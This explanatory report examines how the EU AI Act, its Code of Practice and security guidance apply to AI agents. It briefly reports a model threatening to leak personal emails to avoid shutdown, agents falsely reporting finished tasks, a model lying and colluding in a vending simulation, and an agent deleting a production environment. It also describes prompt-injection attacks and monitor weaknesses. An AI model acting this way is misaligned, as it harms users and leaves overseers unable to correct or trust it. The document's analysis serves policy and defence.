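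Every signatory must examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. They must try to find qualified outside evaluators to test a model as well, unless it is about as safe as one already assessed.

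### What the Code requires about agents

The Commission cites seven points of the chapter as relevant to agents. Five come from Appendix 1.3, a list of possible sources of systemic risk that signatories must draw on when they decide which risks a model poses.

Point 5 of Appendix 1.3.1 covers a model's capability to operate autonomously, and point 7 covers long-horizon planning, forecasting and strategising. A model needs both capabilities to go beyond describing a cyberattack and carry it out over hundreds of steps, changing its approach when a step fails.

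Appendix 1.3.3 lists conditions in which a model operates. They include its access to tools, including other AI models, computing power and physical systems such as critical infrastructure (point 1). They also include the level of human oversight (point 4) and interaction with other AI models and systems (point 12). The same model is more dangerous when it controls equipment at a power station with nobody approving its actions than when it answers questions in a chat window.

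These points influence what the provider must investigate, but they do not prohibit anything. For cyberattacks, the provider might write a scenario in which a criminal gives the model a vulnerability scanner, a place to run code and a list of targets, and then leaves it to work. The provider would test how far the model gets and compare the result with its limits for acceptable risk.

The second paragraph of Appendix 3.2 is probably the most demanding of the seven points, because it determines how realistic such a test must be. Testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as likely misusers could. They must also match the model's expected use, for example with equivalent tools and "scaffolding", the software that runs the model repeatedly as an agent. Expected use includes products that the provider is planning or considering, and products already built on similar models if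 the provider knows of them and cannot exclude similar use of its own model. A provider that sells only plain text access therefore could not reasonably test its model only as a chatbot while its competitors' models are running as coding agents.

Measure 5.1 lists eight examples of safeguards. Point 7 is "techniques to enable safe ecosystems of AI agents", such as model identification, special communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents. An identifier could let a website recognise which model is behind an agent trying to place an order. Point 7 is the only passage in the chapter that mentions AI agents by name. It is optional, because a signatory can choose other safeguards as long as they are adequate for the risk.

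The Commission does not cite some passages that are at least as relevant. Appendix 1.3.1 also lists tool use, including control of a computer through its ordinary interface. Appendix 1.3.2 covers a model's tendencies, including "colluding" with other AI systems and "lawlessness", meaning acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties of a person in a similar position. A provider that followed only the seven cited points would miss some of the behaviour that makes agents hard to govern.

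### Reporting serious incidents

Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but does not specify a number of days. The Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, so the European Commission has adapted the definition to models. The adapted definition covers an incident or malfunction of a model that leads to one of the harms in the Act's definition, as well as serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model or its infrastructure. Samwald and colleagues give signatories the following deadlines.

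| What the model's involvement led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the copying of the model's parameters out of secure storage | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

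The deadlines also apply if the provider has reasonable grounds to suspect that its model caused the harm. For unresolved incidents, the provider must send an update at least every four weeks. The provider must send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, analysing the cause, including the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed. According to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*, the Commission has published a standard form for these reports.

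Each deadline runs from the day the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement, which could be long after the harm. If someone tricks a shop's agent into paying out a large sum, the shop sees the missing money and the software company has the agent's logs, but the model provider may have seen only ordinary-looking requests. The Code therefore requires signatories to tell agent builders and users how to report incidents, and to look for incidents in sources such as the press and research papers.

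Near misses have no reporting deadline of their own. If a security control stops an agent just before it deletes a hospital's records, no serious incident has occurred. The provider must still consider near misses when it reviews its risk assessment and mention related patterns in later incident reports. The lack of a deadline seems to be a weakness for agents, since a blocked action can reveal as much about a model as a completed one.

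Providers of high-risk AI systems report serious incidents separately, under Article 73. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on that duty does not cover incident reporting for systemic-risk models. One failure of a hiring agent could therefore require the builder to report on the system and the model provider to report on the model.

### Models used inside the developer's own company

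A developer can run a new model as an agent on its own computers long before releasing it, for instance to write code or help train the next model. The Code's definition of "use" includes use by the signatory itself, so a signatory may continue to develop or use a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. The signatory's Model Report must describe how it has used the model so far, including for developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. Its security measures must also treat the model as a possible insider threat, for example by isolating it so that it cannot copy its parameters elsewhere.

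The timing is less strict, because the full assessment and the Model Report are due only before the model goes on the market. Signatories must also run lighter tests at suitable points throughout the model's life, which the Commission counts from the start of its main training run. The AI Office may know from the earlier notification that the model exists, but the developer could have used it internally for months before sending a full account of its risks.

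Models that are never sold are harder to classify under the Act. The European Commission considers a model on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. An internal agent that keeps a public online service running could meet this test. An agent that only helps researchers design the next model might not, and the Act's definition of a GPAI model excludes models used for research and development before they are placed on the market. This may leave a gap in a sensitive area, because the Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk.

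### Who has signed the Code

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it complies with the transparency and copyright rules. Meta refused to sign, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. No major Chinese developer is on the list.

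A company that has not signed the Code must explain to the AI Office how its own measures meet Articles 53 and 55, for instance by comparing them with the Code. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models. If a company has signed, the Commission may treat its compliance with the Code as a reason to reduce a fine. These are practical advantages, but signing does not give a company a presumption of conformity, contrary to what Gardhouse and colleagues write. The advantages have mattered more since enforcement of the model rules began in August 2026.

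### When changing a model makes a company its provider

Agent builders usually adapt a model by writing instructions for it, connecting it to tools or fine-tuning it (training it further on their own examples). If each of these changes made the builder a model provider, thousands of small companies would have to comply with Article 53.

The European Commission sets a high threshold for treating a company that modifies a general-purpose model as a provider. In principle, the company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original model.

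By the rule of thumb above, training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^25 operations, so the threshold for a modification is 2 × 10^25. If the software company behind the shop's agent fine-tunes that model on 200 million tokens of old customer conversations, the fine-tuning takes 6 × 5 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^8, or 6 × 10^20 operations. The company would need to do over 33,000 times as much training to reach the threshold.

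If a builder neither knows nor can estimate how much compute the original training took, the threshold becomes a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 for other GPAI models. In the example above, this fallback is six times stricter than the normal test, but it would still not affect the fine-tuning of the shop's agent.

Adding tools and instructions uses no training compute. Suppose the software company connects the model to a payment service and tells it to refund no more than €100. The company has changed the system around the model but not the model's parameters, so the original developer remains the model's provider. The same is true if the company adds memory or connects several agents to one another.

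Companies that cross the threshold only need to document their modification and the data they used for it if the original model carried no systemic risk. For a systemic-risk model, they must notify the Commission and take on the duties in Article 55. The Commission expects few modifications to reach this level at present.

The one-third test is easy to apply, but it measures the compute used to modify a model rather than how much the modification changes what the model does. A small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, and the Code lists this kind of attack among those that safeguards must withstand. Giving a model tools can also change what it can do, without any training. The Commission justifies the threshold by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. This implies that the original provider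 is expected to foresee the effects of smaller modifications. That expectation is fair for common kinds of fine-tuning, but harder to defend for every combination of tools that a customer might assemble.

### What model providers cannot foresee

Gardhouse and colleagues point out that model providers cannot fully anticipate risks that appear only once a model is part of a particular agent, with its own tools and surroundings. In one experiment they describe, the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. The first version lost money. With better models and oversight tools, including a second agent that acted as chief executive, the business did much better in Anthropic's own offices. The same system then lost over $1,000 at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Anthropic's own trials did not predict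 how its agent would perform in another office, so a general test of a model is unlikely to predict the behaviour of every agent that customers build on it.

Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires providers to test models with realistic tools and scaffolding. Measure 7.6 requires them to reassess a model's risks if access to additional tools, or a change in how companies build the model into their products, materially undermines the original reasons for considering it acceptable. If the provider itself makes the change, for example by launching a feature that lets the model control a web browser, it must finish the reassessment before release. A provider that sells agents based on its own model must also monitor how the model behaves inside them.

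This reply works well for tools that the provider supplies and for common products such as coding agents, but less well for private tools. A bank that connects a model to its own payment software may never tell the provider, and the duty to match existing uses covers only uses the provider knows about. The provider can test whether a model follows instructions hidden in an email, but it cannot know that a particular customer will let the agent act on such instructions with access to every account.

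The Code's testing duties are also limited to systemic risks. An agent that refunds the wrong customers or ranks women lower than men can do harm, but a single case is very unlikely to count as systemic. The provider of a smaller model has no duty under Article 55 to look for systemic risks. Preventing such failures mostly falls to the agent's builder and the company that uses it, even though neither may be able to change the model.

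## The view that the law was written for fixed products under human supervision

Model providers cannot foresee how every agent will behave, so the AI Act's rules for AI systems have to prevent most everyday failures. Some critics accept that these rules apply to agents but argue that they suit agents badly, which Gardhouse and colleagues call a problem of "regulatory fit". The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before capable agents existed, and modelled its high-risk rules on EU product safety law. That law covers products such as toys, radio equipment and pressure vessels, whose makers can test a finished design and then sell copies of it.

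### Three assumptions

The critics argue that this approach works only if three conditions hold. The product must have clear boundaries when it goes on sale, so that an assessor knows what to examine. Its risks must stay much the same afterwards, so that the assessment remains valid. And a human must be able to follow what the product does and step in if something goes wrong.

Agents fit all three assumptions poorly. The builder of a hiring agent might assess a product that reads CVs and ranks candidates. A year later, the same agent might search the web for candidates' past work, draw on notes from hundreds of earlier vacancies, and run overnight with no recruiter watching. The original assessment would no longer describe the agent the employer uses. Gardhouse and colleagues say the Act also assumes a clear division of roles, an assumption that matters most when several companies build an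 agent together.

The case for this view comes from a small group of people. Oueslati and Staes-Polet wrote a report on agents under the Act for The Future Society in June 2025. Oueslati then wrote the longer legal paper with Gardhouse and Kolt, and *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) condensed it for the website Tech Policy Press. The three publications are therefore one developing argument rather than independent findings. Nannini and colleagues provide a partial check because they start from technical standards and product law. They agree that agents amplify certain risks but think the Act already addresses those risks in principle.

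Gardhouse and colleagues focus on agents subject to the Act's heaviest duties, those that are high-risk and run on a GPAI model with systemic risk. The rules on accuracy and oversight do not apply to an agent outside the high-risk tier, such as the shop's refund agent. Nannini and colleagues find that no other EU law fully fills this gap before sale. The General Product Safety Regulation probably does not cover standalone software, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers security against attack but not the harm an agent may cause in normal operation.

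### Accuracy and robustness over long tasks

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their life. The provider must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions. Accuracy is roughly how often the outputs are correct, and robustness is how well the system keeps working despite errors, faults and unexpected conditions. These measures suit a system that does one thing repeatedly. A tester can show an image classifier 10,000 labelled photographs and count the mistakes. An agent carries out long tasks in which later steps depend on earlier ones, so a count of mistakes is a poor guide to whether the whole task will succeed.

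#### Project Vend

The critics' main example is the office shop that Anthropic's model Claude ran at a loss. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, which the company ran with Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation firm, for about a month in spring 2025. Claude chose the stock, set the prices, dealt with customers over Slack and asked humans to refill the fridge.

The agent did parts of the job well. It quickly found suppliers of Dutch specialities and turned down orders for sensitive items. But it did not take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, told customers to pay into an account it had made up, and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. After an employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense in a shop where 99% of the customers were staff, the agent announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them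 again within days.

Researchers call this unevenness "jaggedness". A test of whether the agent could find suppliers would have given no warning about the discounts.

The improved version also had to check prices and delivery times before it answered a request. According to Anthropic's report on this second phase, *Project Vend* (2025), the changes largely eliminated the loss-making weeks. But the agent was still easy to mislead. It was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. It also offered an employee a security guard job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Anthropic concluded that the gap between "capable" and "completely robust" was still wide, and the agent's losses at the *Wall Street Journal* support that conclusion.

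#### How small errors add up

Even an agent without such blind spots can fail at long tasks. Suppose it gets each step right 99% of the time, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the task. The probability of completing *n* steps is then 0.99^n, which is about 90% for 10 steps but only about 37% for 100. To complete 100 steps nine times out of ten, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time. A provider could therefore truthfully declare 99% accuracy per step for an agent that fails at nearly two-thirds of its 100-step tasks.

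Real agents seldom meet these conditions, because they can notice and correct mistakes. If an agent corrects nine in ten of its mistakes, the rate of damaging errors falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises to about 90%. Errors are also not independent. The discounts in Project Vend, for example, were the same mistake made repeatedly.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a test in which models run a simulated vending machine business for a year, gives an idea of how well agents can recover from errors. Each run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. If every message carried a 1% risk of ruining the business, practically no run would succeed. Yet OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra turned $500 into about $15,500 on average over five runs. The 37% figure is therefore more useful as a warning about which metric to declare than as a forecast of what agents can do.

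A high score can also hide bad conduct. According to LampLighter (2026), *AI Got Downright Ruthless When Told to Run a Vending Machine*, TechCrunch reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had lied and colluded while achieving the best result in the simulation. Success in a simulation also doesn't guarantee success elsewhere. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which relays an SFGate report, describes a real shop that had no customers and was losing money fast.

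#### Tasks without a right answer

Project Vend supports only part of the critics' argument. The shop's bank balance was a clear measure of success, and the first version plainly failed by it. A better example for the critics is an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance and must balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention. Two competent officials could rank the same families differently. The provider could still check whether the agent had recorded incomes correctly, but no accuracy figure would cover the judgement that matters most to the families. The Act's consistency requirement adds little here, because the Act does not define consistency and testers usually measure it as variation in accuracy or robustness over time.

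Gardhouse and colleagues find robustness more promising, because it concerns stable behaviour in changing conditions. But they object that Article 15 deals mainly with technical faults, for which it suggests backups and fail-safe plans. They cite pricing algorithms at German petrol stations that colluded to raise margins at drivers' expense. A backup system would not have helped, because no component had broken.

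They also describe an Anthropic experiment set in a simulated company, where Claude found emails about a plan to shut it down. It threatened to reveal personal information from other emails unless the managers cancelled the shutdown. An agent like this can be accurate and still pursue its goal by means that no user would accept.

#### The defenders' reply on performance

Defenders of the Act can point out that Article 9 supplements Article 15 by requiring providers to manage risks throughout a system's life. Nannini and colleagues report that the draft standard on risk management requires providers to consider the system's autonomy and adaptiveness. The word "appropriate" in Article 15 also lets a provider choose a metric that suits the task, such as the share of tasks completed successfully or the number of serious errors per thousand tasks. If a provider declared only per-step accuracy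 for a 100-step task, that would be a poor choice of metric, and an authority could object.

The critics answer that Article 9(3) covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, so harm that emerges unexpectedly from an agent's interactions with the world may fall outside it. This limit is probably narrower than it looks, because giving an unpredictable agent fewer tools is also a design choice. The bigger obstacle is that, as Nannini and colleagues find, validated methods for evaluating agents hardly exist yet, especially for groups of agents, so even a provider that wants to test properly may not know how.

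### What Article 14 requires of human oversight

Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A provider can build them into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Under Article 14(4), the people in charge must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

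- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of the human tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or use a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state

A recruiter using the hiring agent should be able to see why a candidate ranked low, move that candidate up, and stop the agent altogether. This is fairly easy if the agent produces a list and then waits, but much harder if it also rejects candidates, books interviews and negotiates start dates.

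#### Speed, irreversible actions and approval fatigue

An agent can take many actions in the time a person needs to understand one. Suppose the hiring agent processes 500 applications and makes 12 tool calls for each. A recruiter who spent ten seconds on each of the 6,000 calls would need almost 17 hours. An automatic shutdown would be faster, but Gardhouse and colleagues note that its designers must specify its triggers in advance. Agents often encounter situations nobody anticipated.

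Stopping an agent also does not undo what it has already done. If the recruiter presses the button after the agent has sent 40 of 60 rejection emails, the other 20 candidates are still under consideration, but some of the first 40 may have accepted other jobs. It is unclear what a "safe state" would be in such a case. Gardhouse and Oueslati report that Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment in December 2025, causing a 13-hour regional outage of Amazon's cloud services. A stop button would have helped only if someone had pressed it before the deletion.

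Approval fatigue limits one obvious remedy, making the agent ask permission, because people who have to approve hundreds of harmless requests tend to stop reading them. Article 14 mentions over-reliance, but a recruiter who is aware of the tendency still has limited time to review requests. Nannini and colleagues cite a legal analysis by Fink, who warns that the overseer can become a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for failures they could not realistically have prevented. Constant approvals also remove much of the reason for using an agent.

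#### How far the Act can accommodate these problems

Nannini and colleagues read Article 14 as allowing different kinds of oversight for different actions. A later review may be enough for an action that the company can reverse. If an action is irreversible and the provider's risk management shows that the remaining risk would be unacceptable, a person must be able to intervene before the agent acts. The agent can continue other work in the meantime, because software can hold back only the steps that depend on the pending decision. For example, the hiring agent could queue its rejection emails for one daily review and keep scheduling interviews, so the recruiter would check 60 emails instead of 6,000 tool calls.

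They also argue that such limits must sit outside the model. Training can reward a model for evading oversight, even when no one intends it to, and a written instruction cannot guarantee that the model will not evade it. In one study they cite, agents reported completing tasks when the state of the computer system showed they had not. A recruiter who read only the agent's summaries would have missed this.

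Two of the critics' points about Article 14 seem overstated. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that deployers are not clearly required to carry out the oversight measures a provider specifies. But Article 13 requires the instructions to describe those measures, and Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions. Gardhouse and Oueslati object that Article 14 relies on human attention and neglects technical infrastructure such as automated logging. That is a fair description of Article 14 alone, but Article 12 requires logging.

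Defenders of the law argue that if nobody can oversee an agent effectively, its provider cannot comply with Article 14 and therefore should not sell it for high-risk use. This seems right in hiring, where a day's delay does little harm to an employer but a wrongful rejection can do considerable harm to a candidate. But providers of hiring systems assess their own compliance before sale, and a provider that overestimates its oversight tools may not find out until something goes wrong.

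#### Using AI to monitor AI

People cannot check everything an agent does, so developers often use one AI model to monitor another. The monitor reviews the agent's actions, the reasoning text the agent generates while planning, or both, and can block an action or alert a person. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, a research organisation within the UK government, defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

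AI systems appear to be getting harder to monitor. Based on tests of frontier models before their release, the AI Security Institute reported on 2 December that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated. In May the institute had warned that the foundations of oversight were likely to erode unless someone intervened.

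The institute's findings are relevant to Article 14 of the AI Act, although it was not testing compliance with the Act. A recruiter who depends on an AI monitor can catch only what the monitor detects. An oversight arrangement that works well with one model may work less well after the builder switches to a newer one, so a provider would have to retest it with each upgrade.

A monitor may also share the weaknesses of the agent it watches. In Project Vend, a second agent acted as chief executive and ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper. Discounts fell by about 80% after it started, but it approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic thought the business may have become profitable despite this supervisor.

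### Change after release

The Act does allow for products that change. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. A high-risk system that has been substantially modified needs a new conformity assessment.

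Providers can avoid repeated assessments of systems that continue to learn after release. Under Article 43(4), a change to such a system is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation at the initial assessment. The following table applies these rules to the hiring agent.

| Change | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The agent uses its documented tools in a different order | No substantial modification, if the provider tested and documented this behaviour |
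| The agent looks up a new job description | No substantial modification, for the same reason |
| The provider retrains the model on recruiters' decisions without having planned to | Substantial modification if this affects compliance, for example by making the rankings less accurate |
| An employer starts using the agent to choose which staff to dismiss | Substantial modification, because the intended purpose changes |
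| Stored notes gradually change which candidates the agent prefers | Uncertain, and impossible to judge if nobody can detect the change |

#### Why drift is hard to classify

The last row is a case of behavioural drift. Suppose the agent stores a note after each vacancy on which candidates the recruiter invited, and retrieves these notes when it ranks the next group. If recruiters have mostly invited graduates of two universities, the agent may start to favour those graduates. Recruiters then see more of them in the shortlists and invite more, which produces more notes of the same kind. Nobody has altered the code or the model, each note looks harmless, and the modification can't be traced to a particular day.

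Product law is of little help in such a case. The Commission's Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product rules, treats updated software as a new product when all three of these conditions are met: the update changes the product's functions, type or performance in a way the original risk assessment did not anticipate; the hazard changes or the risk grows; and someone makes the modified product available or puts it into service. This test works for a software patch, which has a release date and an author, but not for drift, which has neither. Nannini and colleagues consider this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current framework, and think that Article 3(23) only partly resolves it.

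#### When nobody can trace the drift

They conclude from this that high-risk agents with untraceable behavioural drift cannot satisfy the Act's essential requirements. A provider must be able to show that its agent still behaves within the limits of the original assessment. If the provider cannot distinguish ordinary variation from a departure from those limits, it cannot demonstrate that the agent meets the requirements on accuracy, robustness, logging and human oversight, or that its monitoring after sale is adequate.

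Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that this was "the current legal position". The high-risk rules have since been postponed, so the conclusion will apply to new hiring agents only from December 2027. It applies only to agents in the high-risk tier, and it does not rule out memory or learning as long as the provider can trace their effects.

To trace those effects, a provider would save regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and permissions, and compare its behaviour with a baseline from the original assessment. It would also need thresholds that trigger a review, and a written procedure for deciding whether a change is substantial. For the hiring agent, the builder could run the same 200 test CVs every month and compare the shortlists with those from release day. If the share of women among the top candidates fell by more than a set amount, the builder would suspend the agent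 and reassess it. However, a study by Rath, which Nannini and colleagues cite, found that drift in groups of agents is measurable but does not progress steadily, so a monthly test could miss a sudden shift.

Critics can take the conclusion as evidence that the law does not fit agents, while defenders can reply that the law is working, since an employer should not rely on a hiring agent whose preferences have changed without its maker's knowledge. For hiring, the defenders have the better argument. Traceability depends largely on engineering choices, and a builder that cannot trace the effects of memory can clear the agent's notes between vacancies. The agent then no longer learns from experience, though that learning may be one reason customers bought it.

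The Act works less well for agents already on the market when its rules start to apply. These agents stay outside the rules until their design changes significantly, which Recital 177 treats as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. An authority would have to show that the agent had changed, but the Act does not require a builder outside the rules to keep the snapshots that could prove it.

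### Misuse, privacy and unequal access

Criminals can use agents to attack others, or hijack other people's agents. In one case of prompt injection that the critics describe, instructions hidden in a website led Google's coding agent Antigravity to steal a user's login details and send them out. Article 15(5) of the Act lists attacks such as poisoned training data but does not name prompt injection. Gardhouse and colleagues add that safeguards aimed at single requests can miss a harmful plan made up of innocent-looking steps. However, Article 15(5) also sets a general duty to resist attempts by outsiders to alter a system's use or outputs, which is broad enough to cover hidden instructions. Article 9 also requires providers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. High-risk agents therefore seem to be covered by general rules but to lack detailed guidance.

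Agents create a privacy problem because they carry information from one setting to another. An assistant that books a medical appointment may need to share a patient's history with the clinic, but it should not share the patient's finances. In 2025 a start-up's agent disclosed confidential details of a possible company acquisition to an outsider, then sent an apology that nobody had approved. Article 10 of the Act governs data sets for training and testing, but an agent gathers much of its data while it works. Defenders of the Act can reply that this is mainly a matter for the GDPR, which limits the purposes for which companies may use personal data and requires them to review their impact assessments when risks change. In February 2026 the Spanish data protection authority confirmed in guidance on agents that a company remains responsible for its agent's data processing, however autonomous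 the agent is. But a company may still struggle to list in advance what data its agent will use and why.

Critics also worry that agents will mostly benefit people and companies that already have money and technical skills. Agents that work better in some languages than in others could widen the gap. The Act encourages providers to make systems accessible and gives small companies preferential access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can test products under supervision, but most of its provisions on equal access are voluntary. Unequal access is the weakest of the critics' complaints about the Act itself, because a law on product safety and fundamental rights can forbid unfair hiring agents but is poorly suited to deciding who can afford good agents. Public spending and education policy are more obvious ways to address that problem.

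### What the critics would change

Gardhouse and Oueslati propose two remedies that would not change the text of the Act. One is for the European Commission to ensure that the harmonised standards for high-risk systems explicitly cover agents. They want the standards to explain how people can oversee autonomous agents, how companies should manage personal data that an agent collects continuously, and how accuracy, consistency and robustness apply to open-ended tasks. The Future Society had predicted in a 2025 report that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents" (quoted by Nannini and colleagues). The draft standards take some account of autonomy, but little time is left to change them.

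The other remedy is guidance from the AI Office for providers of GPAI models with systemic risk. It would explain how far these providers must foresee the agents that customers build on their models, and what safeguards against loss of control are adequate. It would also cover harm that arises only when agents interact, even though no single model's output is harmful. The Code of Practice recognises this risk but does not make clear what, if anything, model providers must do about it. Guidance would be quicker to revise than a standard, an advantage while agents are changing quickly.

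Both proposals suggest that the critics and the Commission disagree less in practice than the title of the critics' article implies. If better standards and guidance would close the gaps, the Act's general requirements must be broad enough to cover agents.

In the longer paper, Gardhouse and colleagues go further. They want regulators to look beyond models and systems to the surroundings in which agents work, including their tools, permissions and interfaces. They recommend that regulators continuously monitor how agents behave instead of relying on periodic reports, and that the AI Office or another central body pool the information that companies already submit. They also want authorities to have more technical expertise. They point out that the approach of California and New York, where the heavier duties depend on the developer's size, could miss capable agents from smaller companies.

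Gardhouse and colleagues' focus on tools and permissions follows well from the failures they describe. A limit on how much stock the office shop could give away would have worked no matter what customers wrote to the agent. The company that deploys an agent often controls such limits, yet the Act places lighter duties on deployers than on providers. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest looking to contract law, tort law and financial regulation for a way to correct this, but they leave the details to future work.

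## The view that agents should be contained: guidance from security agencies

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from six security agencies dated 1 May 2026, focuses mainly on agents' tools and permissions, which the AI Act's critics also want regulators to examine. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK.

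The six agencies start from what an agent could damage if it malfunctioned or an attacker took control of it, whereas the AI Act starts from the agent's intended purpose.

### The premise that agents may behave unexpectedly

The agencies advise organisations to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. They therefore advise putting resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. In their view, organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. The agencies also suggest considering alternatives, since dropping a low-value process may be safer than automating it.

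The agencies do not define "low-risk task", but they recommend classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. For the shop's agent, looking up an order would rank low and deleting customer records would rank high. A €40 refund would rank in between, because the shop may not get the money back but can afford to lose it.

An agent can cause harm even when no one is attacking it. The agencies describe an agent that is told to keep a system running as much as possible and disables security updates because they require restarts. Testing may not reveal such behaviour in advance, because agents may behave differently during an evaluation. The agencies also warn that minor changes in wording can alter the results of existing tests. A good test result is therefore a weak reason for giving an agent wide access.

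The agencies want organisations to manage these risks within their existing cyber security programmes. A company that already controls staff accounts, keeps logs and rehearses its response to break-ins has much of what it needs. But the agencies acknowledge that controls designed for people do not always work for agents.

### Prompt injection and least privilege

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, causing it to act against the wishes of its user or operator. The attack works because the model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of any emails or web pages as a single input.

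In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone enters database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by using queries that never treat the user's input as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent protection, because a model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to give priority to their instructions or by marking outside text as data, but neither measure creates a firm boundary between instructions and data. David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

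David C recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who has fewer. The worst outcome of a prompt injection is then whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong technology for a job if the company cannot tolerate the risk that remains after adding safeguards.

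One rule he cites is that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. Under that rule, while the shop's agent read a customer's message, it could see only that customer's orders and request only refunds that the customer could claim.

The rule is a strict version of least privilege, the principle of giving a program only the access its task needs. The principle matters more for agents than for most software because an agent may combine its permissions in a sequence that nobody planned, rather than follow steps a programmer wrote down.

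### How OWASP extended its advice from models to agents

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes lists of the ten most serious security risks for various kinds of software. OWASP included "excessive agency" in its list for applications built on language models before it had a list for agents. The entry was eighth in an earlier edition, labelled *LLM08*, and sixth in the 2025 edition.

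OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as a vulnerability that allows damaging actions when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, regardless of what caused that output. The vulnerability has three root causes: the system has functions it does not need, its permissions are too wide, or it can take high-impact actions without anyone's approval.

OWASP illustrates all three with an assistant that summarises incoming email using an add-on that can also send messages. A malicious email causes the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. The developer could have guarded against this by using an add-on that only reads mail, giving it read-only permission to the mailbox, or requiring the user to press "send" on every message. The first two safeguards are more dependable because the third works only if the user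 reads each draft. Limiting the number of messages per hour would reduce the damage but not prevent the theft.

OWASP also recommends that the systems an agent connects to, such as a payment service, decide for themselves whether to allow each request.

By late 2025, the OWASP project had an entry on excessive agency but needed to cover the security of agents in more depth, according to Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. OWASP (2025) reports that more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies contributed to the new list, and that a board with members from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute helped evaluate it.

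| Entry in the agentic list | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Malicious content changes what the agent is trying to do |
| Tool misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Leaked or inherited credentials let the agent go beyond its intended scope |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | Someone tampers with a tool or other component that the agent loads |
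| Unexpected code execution | Ordinary language leads the agent to run harmful code |
| Memory and context poisoning | False or malicious material in memory changes later behaviour |
| Insecure communication between agents | Forged messages misdirect other agents |
| Cascading failures | A false signal spreads through connected systems and grows in effect |
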